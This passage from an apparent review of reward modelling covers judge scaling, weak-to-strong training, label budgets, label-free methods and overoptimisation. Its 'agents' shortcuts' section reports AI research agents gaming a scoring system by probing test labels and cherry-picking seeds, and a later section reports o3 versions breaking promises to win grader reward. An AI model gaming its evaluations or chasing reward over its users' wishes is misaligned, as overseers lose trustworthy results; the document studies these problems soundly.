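*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that larger judges were much better at training policies for creative writing. The team first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as labels. The reference judge then labelled other pairs, which they used to train generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these gave only a verdict and others reasoned first. Each judge trained a policy by repeatedly choosing between two new stories the policy had written.

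The team rated the policies on the Elo scale from chess, with the reference judge deciding each match. They then fitted a formula to 16 combinations of judge and policy, most of them with a 4-billion-parameter policy. In this fit, doubling the judge's size raised the policy's rating by 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for judges that reasoned. Leads of that size mean winning about 69% and 66% of matches, respectively.

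The results behind these figures are uneven. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with an 8-billion one raised the average of the policy's five best ratings by only 46 points, and going from 8 to 14 billion added another 117. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion one. Judges larger than the policy still clearly helped, but Raychev and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that judging stories is harder than writing them.

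### Why both results can hold

The three-point gap on RMGAP reflects a difference in method as well as size. The 235-billion-parameter model ranked all four responses at once, while the 7-billion one scored each response using the probabilities it gave to particular words. When the smaller model also ranked all four at once, its accuracy fell to 58.23%, 11.5 points below the larger model's. That is a little over two points per doubling in size, although the larger model also belongs to a newer generation.

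The gain was similar with a second method, in which the models wrote a score for each response. Accuracy rose from 43.77% with 7 billion parameters to 58.08% with 235 billion. The smaller model's result is below chance, probably because it gave many responses the same score and Zhou and Li count ties as errors.

The Skywork model matched the 235-billion-parameter model after training on 26 million comparisons, whereas the larger model relied on a prompt alone. Skywork was also much more consistent, ranking the four responses identically under all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, against 16% for the larger model. RMGAP's results are thus consistent with a benefit from size, but they also depend heavily on training and on how the judge gives its verdict.

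The two studies also measure different quantities. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a judge is right, but the effect on a policy depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time, but one errs at random and the other errs whenever the worse story is longer. Over thousands of verdicts, random mistakes largely cancel out, so the first judge pushes the policy slowly in the right direction. The second judge also trains it to write longer stories. A small improvement in accuracy could therefore change the policy a lot or not at all.

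Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge's labels more often than answer-only judges did at every size, yet the answer-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. They also saved copies of one reasoning judge during its training, and a copy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%.

There is a less welcome explanation for part of the gain in Elo. The reference judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, and all the smaller judges learned from its labels. Larger judges may simply copy its tastes more closely, including tastes that people don't share. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the highest rating began with the same line. When a different language model compared the policies from answer-only and reasoning judges, it preferred the answer-only ones in just 42 of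 80 cases, which is too close to call. No people judged the stories. (The effect of size on overoptimisation comes up later.)

### Which accuracy predicts a better policy

A reward model's accuracy under distribution shift might predict the quality of the trained policy better than its accuracy on familiar comparisons. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardDance* with two image generators, Seedream and FLUX. They trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters to judge which of two images better fits a prompt, then trained the generators against them. They measured accuracy on familiar comparisons with 2,500 held-out pairs from the training data, and accuracy under shift with more than 4,000 pairs from public benchmarks. People then checked whether the generators' images contained what the prompts described.

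| Reward model | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Seedream score | FLUX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on familiar pairs but more accurate on shifted pairs, and it produced a much better Seedream model. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data matters more when choosing a reward model.

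The evidence for this is thin. Across the five reward models, Seedream's score had a correlation of 0.89 with shifted accuracy and 0.82 with familiar accuracy, calculated from the table. FLUX's score correlated more strongly with familiar accuracy (0.88) than with shifted accuracy (0.75). Shifted accuracy also rose with every increase in model size, so the two effects can't be separated with only five models. The finding is plausible, because a policy in training soon produces outputs unlike those in the comparison data, but establishing it would take many more reward models, including several of the same size.

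### What improves with size

Larger reward models seem to transfer better to new subjects and formats, as GENIES found for its extreme shifts. They are also better at noticing planted flaws, although WorldPM's smallest model improved at this too as its training data grew.

The evidence on misleading cues is more mixed. GENIES found no average improvement with size on its probing shifts, but the Skywork models did improve on a similar test, RM-Bench, which groups comparisons by whether style favours the better or the worse response. When style favoured the better one, accuracy was already 90.3% at 0.6 billion parameters and reached 91.9% at 8 billion. When style favoured the worse one, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.1% over the same range. The older 70-billion-parameter model got only 54.0% on these pairs, no better than the smallest Skywork model.

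A difference in the training data could explain this. GENIES' small training sets often contained no examples showing that a cue was unreliable. The Skywork models trained on millions of checked pairs, which probably included many where the plainer response was better. A larger model may be better at learning from such exceptions, but only if the data contains them. A developer who has only cheap comparisons, in which clarity and correctness always go together, shouldn't expect a bigger reward model to learn which one matters.

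Increasing model size has helped least with questions of taste. Larger WorldPM models didn't predict people's opinions better than smaller ones until the researchers adjusted for style. People disagree about how long or how formal an answer should be, and a single score can't match all their preferences. Even on RMGAP, where the prompt makes the user's wishes clear, the best judge picked the right response out of four only 49% of the time.

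Judging correctness on hard problems is the skill closest to what developers need for expensive comparisons, and progress on it has been uneven. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise the correct response to a difficult question. On its reasoning questions, the Skywork models built on Qwen3 scored 66%, 69%, 64% and 67%, in order of size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The Skywork model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 76%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general language model that reasons before giving a verdict, scored 90% at its highest setting. On these questions, reasoning through the problem helped more than increasing the size of the Skywork models.

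WorldPM tested reward models on pairs of answers to graduate-level science questions. The best 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 57.6% of the time, and the best 72-billion-parameter model did so 63.8% of the time. Both had trained on 15 million forum pairs and about 800,000 further comparisons.

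## Many unreliable labels or a few reliable ones

A developer who needs better judgements on hard questions, such as WorldPM's graduate-level science questions, will probably want labels for them. Suppose the developer has $500,000, the size of a typical human-data contract. At $1.30 each, that buys about 385,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, many of whom can't tell which answer is right. The same money buys 5,000 comparisons from experts who charge $100 an hour and need an hour for each. The developer could also split the money between the two groups, or buy no labels and rely on what the language model learned in pretraining.

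The easy-to-hard experiments used only labels for cases that people can judge reliably. Nearly all of those labels are correct, but they give no direct evidence about hard cases. Having people label hard cases would provide that evidence, though some of the labels would be wrong. How much harm those errors do depends on whether they are random or systematic.

In the earlier example of clear wrong answers and unclear right ones, suppose labellers pick the right answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are random. With enough labels, the reward model will score the right answer 0.85 points higher, which is the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 70% preference. It will rank every such pair correctly, even though 30% of its labels were wrong.

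Now suppose that clear writing misleads the labellers, so they pick the right answer only 40% of the time. The model will score the wrong answer 0.41 points higher than the right one, and more labels will make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The developer would have done better with easy labels alone, which led to a prediction of 50% in the simplest version of the example.

Real labellers make both kinds of mistake. *WildReward (2026)* used a very cheap source of labels, the feedback users give in ordinary conversations with chatbots. Its reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did better on standard benchmarks than some conventional ones with 70 billion. But users can't object to mistakes they don't notice, so this feedback is probably least informative about expensive comparisons.

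### A weak model as the teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a standard way to study training on unreliable labels. The OpenAI team wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the human supervisors.

The experiment has three steps. The researchers train the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the student's improvement over its teacher, and the team measured it by the performance gap recovered:

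$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on correctly labeled test examples, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60%, the ceiling is 70% and the student gets 61%, the PGR is 1/10, or 10%. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 (or 100%) if it matches the ceiling. Hase and colleagues used a similar measure for easy examples, but their baseline was the larger model with no examples.

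Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were very weak. The largest students often recovered more than half.

The results were much worse on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In these 2023 experiments, a strong reward model trained in the ordinary way on a weak model's labels was only slightly better than the weak model. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the weak model was not much smaller than the strong one.

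### Why comparisons were harder

In the 2024 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent this kind of comparison in a natural or salient way. A model trained on millions of reviews probably already has a feature for whether a review is positive, but it may not have one for which of two chatbot replies a labeller would prefer. If so, the student has to learn the task from the weak labels, and it learns the teacher's mistakes at the same time.

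The training runs are consistent with this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. A student with unlimited weak labels could eventually copy its teacher exactly, which would give a PGR of 0. So adding more unreliable labels can eventually do harm. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its bounds are more favourable when the teacher is accurate and well calibrated, and when the student doesn't train on the labels for too long.

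Burns and colleagues tried several remedies on the reward-modelling task. One was bootstrapping, in which the teacher trains a slightly larger model, that model trains a larger one, and so on up to the student. This helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models. Stopping each run at its most accurate point raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

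The best remedy was to first train the student to generate the replies in the comparison data, both good and bad, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This was meant to make the qualities of replies more salient to the model, and it raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. Combined with ideal stopping, it brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned things from them that a real developer's data would not contain.

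In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a generative reward model. (This Wang is not the WorldPM author.) They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write pairs of responses to each prompt, without preference labels, then trained it on 400,000 labelled comparisons. It scored 11 points higher on RewardBench than a standard reward model trained on the same labels, and 5.1 points higher than a standard generative one. Part of the gain came from a separate change that discouraged overconfident verdicts.

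On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got the best results with a different remedy, rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, found only weak evidence for the method when a model with half a billion parameters taught one with 8 billion. The method beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant. The larger model still generalised beyond its teacher on all 21.

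A small model may also be a poor substitute for a person. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for a strong model to copy than a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make the results too optimistic. On the language tasks, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

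Pretraining may inflate the results too, because the students had probably read text similar to the test questions. To check this, the team had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a newer vision model that had never seen any labels. The PGR was still between about 40% and 60%, so strong models can sometimes do better than the weak labels they are trained on, even without this advantage.

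### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported far better results on chat preferences in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models learned from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of chat comparisons, and the tests also included pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

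Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with a vague suggestion of where to start. The agents chose their own experiments, shared their findings and code, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days. The work took about 800 hours in total across the agents and cost roughly $18,000.

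One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, reached 0.78. It treats the teacher's label as evidence about which response is better and weighs it against the student's prediction.

The method starts by asking the untrained student to compare each pair of responses, in several wordings and in both orders. Each time, it records a margin, which is how much more probable "A" is than "B" as the student's answer. Three wordings give six margins per pair. Their average is an initial estimate of the chance that A is better, and their spread shows how stable that estimate is.

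Next, the method estimates how often the teacher picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. Both rates can vary from pair to pair with the teacher's confidence, the size and spread of the student's margins, and whether the two models agree. The method has no correct labels, so it looks for the rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.

It then combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. If the teacher picked A,

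$$P(A\text{ is better})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

where p is the student's initial estimate that A is better, a is the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and b is the chance that it picks A when B is better. Suppose the student gives A a 30% chance. If the teacher is unreliable on such pairs, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the result is 46%, and the method narrowly overrules the teacher. If the teacher is more reliable, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the result is 79%, and the teacher's label stands.

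Finally, the method softens the less certain estimates and trains the student on them. The trained student should be more accurate than the untrained one, so the method uses its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, recalculates the labels and retrains the student. It does this twice. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden facts and refitting a model to them.

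This helps only if the teacher and student make different mistakes. If both favour answers that are clearly written but wrong, Bayes' rule will increase confidence in the wrong labels.

One simpler method trained the student on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and reached 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the comparisons whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation, for example because similar comparisons had the same label.

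### Did the methods transfer?

The score of 0.97 needs some caution because the agents learned after every submission how close their predictions were to the correct labels. They were in effect tuning their methods on the test. A developer with no correct labels for the hard cases couldn't do this, and could only search for a method on a task with known answers and hope that it carries over.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested this by applying two of the best chat methods to maths and code, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the best result from human-tuned methods. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own judgements, which were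 much less accurate on code.

The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using a set of helpfulness comparisons and Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, which resembles the lack of salience that Burns and colleagues suspected. But this was a single trial of one method, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Its preferences might have been more useful if it could have reasoned first.

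### The agents' shortcuts

Some of the agents found ways to get a high PGR without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

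Other agents exploited the scoring system. An agent could find the correct label for a test example by changing only that prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. They disqualified the entries they caught, but new shortcuts appeared after they patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Tests on a separate dataset from a similar source didn't always expose the shortcuts, because some of the same patterns held there. So the transfer from chat to maths and code is better evidence than the score of 0.97.

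### Dividing a budget

So far the student has trained only on the teacher's labels, but a result from Burns and colleagues suggests that adding a few correct labels could help a lot. On a set of language tasks, a simple probe trained with correct labels on the student's hidden representation scored 72%. When the researchers trained the student on weak labels before fitting the probe with correct ones, it scored 78%, close to the 82% from training the whole model on correct labels. The weak labels had apparently made the right answer easier to find in the representation, even though many of them were wrong.

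Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between reliable and unreliable labels. They priced a reliable label at $1 and an unreliable one at $0.10. These prices are fictional, and the real price of expensive labels would be much higher. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the unreliable labels. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained on those first and then on the reliable ones.

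They found that, averaged over five language tasks, the best use of a budget of up to $64 was to buy only unreliable labels, because the student would have learned little from the few reliable ones that money could buy. Between $256 and $512, a mixture worked best, because there was enough money for the student to learn most of what it could from unreliable labels and still get some reliable ones. From $1,024 upwards, buying only reliable labels worked best.

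The next table gives the best accuracy for each budget on three of the tasks. In the third column, the prompt for each example included two solved examples.

| Budget | Accuracy | With two solved examples | Unreliable share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The share of labels that are unreliable can be misleading because those labels are so cheap. At a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were unreliable, but they accounted for only about half the spending. At $1,025, unreliable labels accounted for about 4%.

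The solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 5 points at a budget of $65, even though their labels came from the weak model. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more salient to the student. They also tried using the reliable labels on the examples the student was least sure about after its first round of training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, a gain within the margin of error, and made no difference at larger budgets.

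These were tasks with two possible answers, mostly about everyday reasoning, and the reliable labels were the answers in the dataset. The dollar thresholds therefore won't apply to expensive comparisons. WorldPM still supports the general idea of using a mixture, because its forum votes, which were unreliable and cost almost nothing, made a small set of ordinary labels much more effective.

### How much to spend on each label

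Mallen and Belrose also tested larger student models on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Even 1,024 reliable labels didn't consistently bring out the knowledge stored in Llama 3 8B, but 256 brought out most of it in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's system accepted. It had already received a lot of other training, so its size may not be the reason. Still, the results suggest that stronger models need fewer labels, which would make it worthwhile to spend more on each one.

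Mallen and Belrose credit this framing to Buck Shlegeris, who argued in July 2024 that overseeing AI systems is a question of cost more than of possibility. He thinks the more common case will be a system that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could judge after a long investigation, rather than the often-imagined system whose actions nobody could ever understand. Suppose an AI agent submits a change to a large program. A skilled reviewer might find a hidden security flaw in a week, but nobody can review every change for that long. The developer has to decide how much to spend on reviewing each action, and that budget determines how subtle a flaw the reviewers can catch.

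If strong models learn a lot from each label, the best way to train a reward model may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do now and put far more effort into each. A week-long review for each label would be reasonable for 500 labels but absurd for 100,000. Shlegeris suggested this as a neglected possibility and asked for research on how the trade-off between the number and quality of labels changes with model size. Mallen and Belrose provide early evidence on this question, which they describe as weak.

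The argument doesn't cover every case. Some actions may be so subtle that reviewing one would take more than the whole project's budget, so being able to review it in principle wouldn't help. Expensive labels may also arrive too late, for instance if an agent has to wait for a review before continuing.

Jacob Hilton asks a related question in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, where alignment data means the human judgements used to make a model behave as people intend. If developers will need a lot of it, they should prepare to delegate the work to many people, train them, check their labels and guard against deliberate errors. If they will need only a little, they can examine every label closely and perhaps even consult the public.

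Hilton sees reasons to expect either. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and a model that already understands what people mean by good behaviour might need only a short instruction to aim for it. But reinforcement learning has needed vast numbers of rewards even for simple video games. There should also be some minimum amount of information people must supply, however large the model is. And as models take on harder and more specialised work, people may have to specify more about how to do it.

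A developer should keep some expensive labels for testing, even if it buys only a few, because a large network can fit a small training set without learning what the labels measure. A random sample of 400 held-out comparisons is enough to measure pairwise accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. EleutherAI makes a similar point about weak-to-strong training, where results varied so much between tasks that even a developer training on cheap labels would need some trustworthy ones to know whether the training had worked.

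### Training without human labels

A more radical option is to let the model produce all the training labels. Jiaxin Wen, who led the study with AI agents, also led an earlier one on this approach. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of labels that fit together in the model's view. It scores a set of labels by

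$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I$$

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, and P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to that label after reading the other examples with their labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A, and α sets how much weight the first term gets. A set of labels scores highly if the model can guess each one from the rest, which is likely when they all follow one concept that the model already has.

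Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score and usually rejects those that don't, rejecting them more often as the search goes on. Because it can return to earlier examples, it often recovers from bad initial labels.

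On Alpaca, a set of chat comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these labels reached 68.0% accuracy, against 65.5% for the same model trained on crowdworkers' labels. On school maths and common misconceptions, the method came within about a point of training on correct labels. The team also labelled 5,000 comparisons this way, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. These scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer.

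The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. The researchers showed this with comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* gives a theoretical version of this condition, in which such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. A developer who wants correctness may instead get a different salient concept, as happened with several label-free methods in Canavan and colleagues' stress tests.

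Another approach makes comparisons from ordinary text. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, split web documents in two and trained reward models to score the real continuation of a passage above continuations from other documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average, and by up to 16.1 on its maths questions. The approach assumes that what makes a continuation fit its document also makes a response good. This assumption is reasonable as a starting point but can fail, because a persuasive wrong proof can fit its opening as well as a correct one.

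Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, made the artificial comparisons more specific by taking captions of web images and changing one detail, such as the colour of a fence. They then trained a scoring head on a frozen model to prefer the original caption. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark for judging responses about images. They used human labels only to choose which layer of the model to read.

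The choice of comparisons determined much of what the heads learned, as human labels usually do. The team trained one head to prefer captions written by people over those written by a model, and it scored 36% on another benchmark, well below chance. The two kinds of caption differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the head had learned those differences too. In another test, the researchers divided the altered captions into two groups by whether a standard image-and-text model could detect the change, and trained a head on each. The two heads had nearly the same benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points when judging which captions described things that weren't in the image.

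## Training a policy against a reward model, and correcting it with fresh labels

Pairwise accuracy is an average over held-out pairs, but a policy trained on a reward model's scores shifts towards the outputs that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. An error too rare to affect the average can therefore come to dominate the policy's outputs.

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest place to see this. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains an invented citation, and that the reward model scores these answers above all others. On a scale where the true quality of the other answers averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, the answers with invented citations are at −3. The reward model ranks the other answers perfectly. Its accuracy on random pairs is then 99.8%, because only about one pair in 500 sets an invented citation against an ordinary answer. If the quality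 of the ordinary answers follows a bell curve, best-of-n gives these results:

| n | Chance that an invented citation wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.0 |

Increasing the number of samples from one to 100 makes the chosen answer much better, despite occasional failures. With 1,000 samples, the chosen answer is on average worse than a single random one, although the reward model hasn't changed.

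Reinforcement learning can make the rare answers common. If training penalizes drift from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 1 and the answers with invented citations score 7 points above the rest, their share rises from 0.1% to just over half.

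### Measuring overoptimisation

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Checking each policy with human labels would have cost too much, so the team replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project and used its score as the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and used their scores as "proxy" rewards. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

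They measured how far a policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become and averages it over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

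The starting policy has a gold reward of 0. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well in tests with n up to 60,000.

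Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, but β fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the policy could move further before the gold reward dropped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, but beyond that, more comparisons helped. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while going through the same data four times made no difference. The threshold may be specific to this setup, because Gao and colleagues say it contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings. Askell and colleagues also got useful results from 500 comparisons after first training on pairs from the web.

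A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation. It didn't overoptimise any sooner, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both policies. Stiennon and colleagues had used a penalty on the KL divergence partly to keep the policy on familiar text. Here, the penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL distance from the starting policy, and its effect was like that of stopping training early. The team warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

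Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose that the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. The expected gold reward of an output with proxy score s is then

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, the policy improves by half as much as the proxy predicts, but more optimisation never makes it worse. The policy gets worse only if the proxy makes other kinds of error, such as occasionally overrating invented citations by a huge amount. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because the policy moves to outputs unlike the training data, where rules the proxy has learned, such as preferring longer answers, stop working.

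The gold reward in these experiments is itself a reward model's score, so the curves measure how far the proxy departs from its labels, but not how far those labels differ from what people would want after a careful look. If labellers can't recognise an invented citation, a gold reward built from their judgements will keep rising as the policy invents more citations. A rising gold curve is thus only weak evidence that the policy is improving on outputs that nobody can judge reliably.

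The laws might also fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which Gao and colleagues' policies could not do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader rewards one thing and their users or developers want another. Versions from later in a training run without safety training were more likely to do what the grader rewards. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when taught that it rewards honesty.

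### How far a given number of comparisons goes

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence the policy may use, σ the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

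$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data give no information about the rest. So even perfect use of the comparisons can't beat picking the best of those 2pM. A KL budget of K limits the gain in the same way, because best-of-n uses a KL divergence of a little under log n. A developer who allows a K much larger than log(pM) is optimising harder than the data can support.

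Such growth is very slow. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%.

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of chatbot responses. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

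The evidence for the square root is weaker, since a straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation. When the team added noise that reversed a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted both larger proxies significantly better. Each fit uses ten trained reward models.

The older law describes how gold reward rises and falls as a policy moves away from its starting point, but its coefficients need refitting for each reward model. The new law describes only the height of the peak, which it relates to the amount of data. Near the start, both laws make the gain roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The team located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer would have to estimate by buying labels.

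Aouad and colleagues' theory also leaves out generalization, which is most of what a reward model does. It treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a paraphrase of either. But in the experiment, the reward models scored only responses to prompts they had never seen, and their scores were useful. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the theory's explanation for it. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and the larger ones added more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts. The team also trained no policies, although reweighting the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning gave nearly the same fits as best-of-n.

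### Accurate but slow teachers

Reinforcement learning can also go badly with a reward model that ranks every output correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that the policy may learn very slowly if the scores of its likely outputs are too close together. (Razin also led the comparison of explicit and implicit reward models.)

A reinforcement learning update makes an output more probable if it scored above the policy's average and less probable if it scored below, in proportion to the difference. If a policy's typical answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. The spread of scores over the outputs the policy currently produces is measured by their variance, called the reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a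 fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance, but developers usually put scores on a standard scale first. On that scale, a low variance means most of the reward model's range separates outputs the policy rarely produces.

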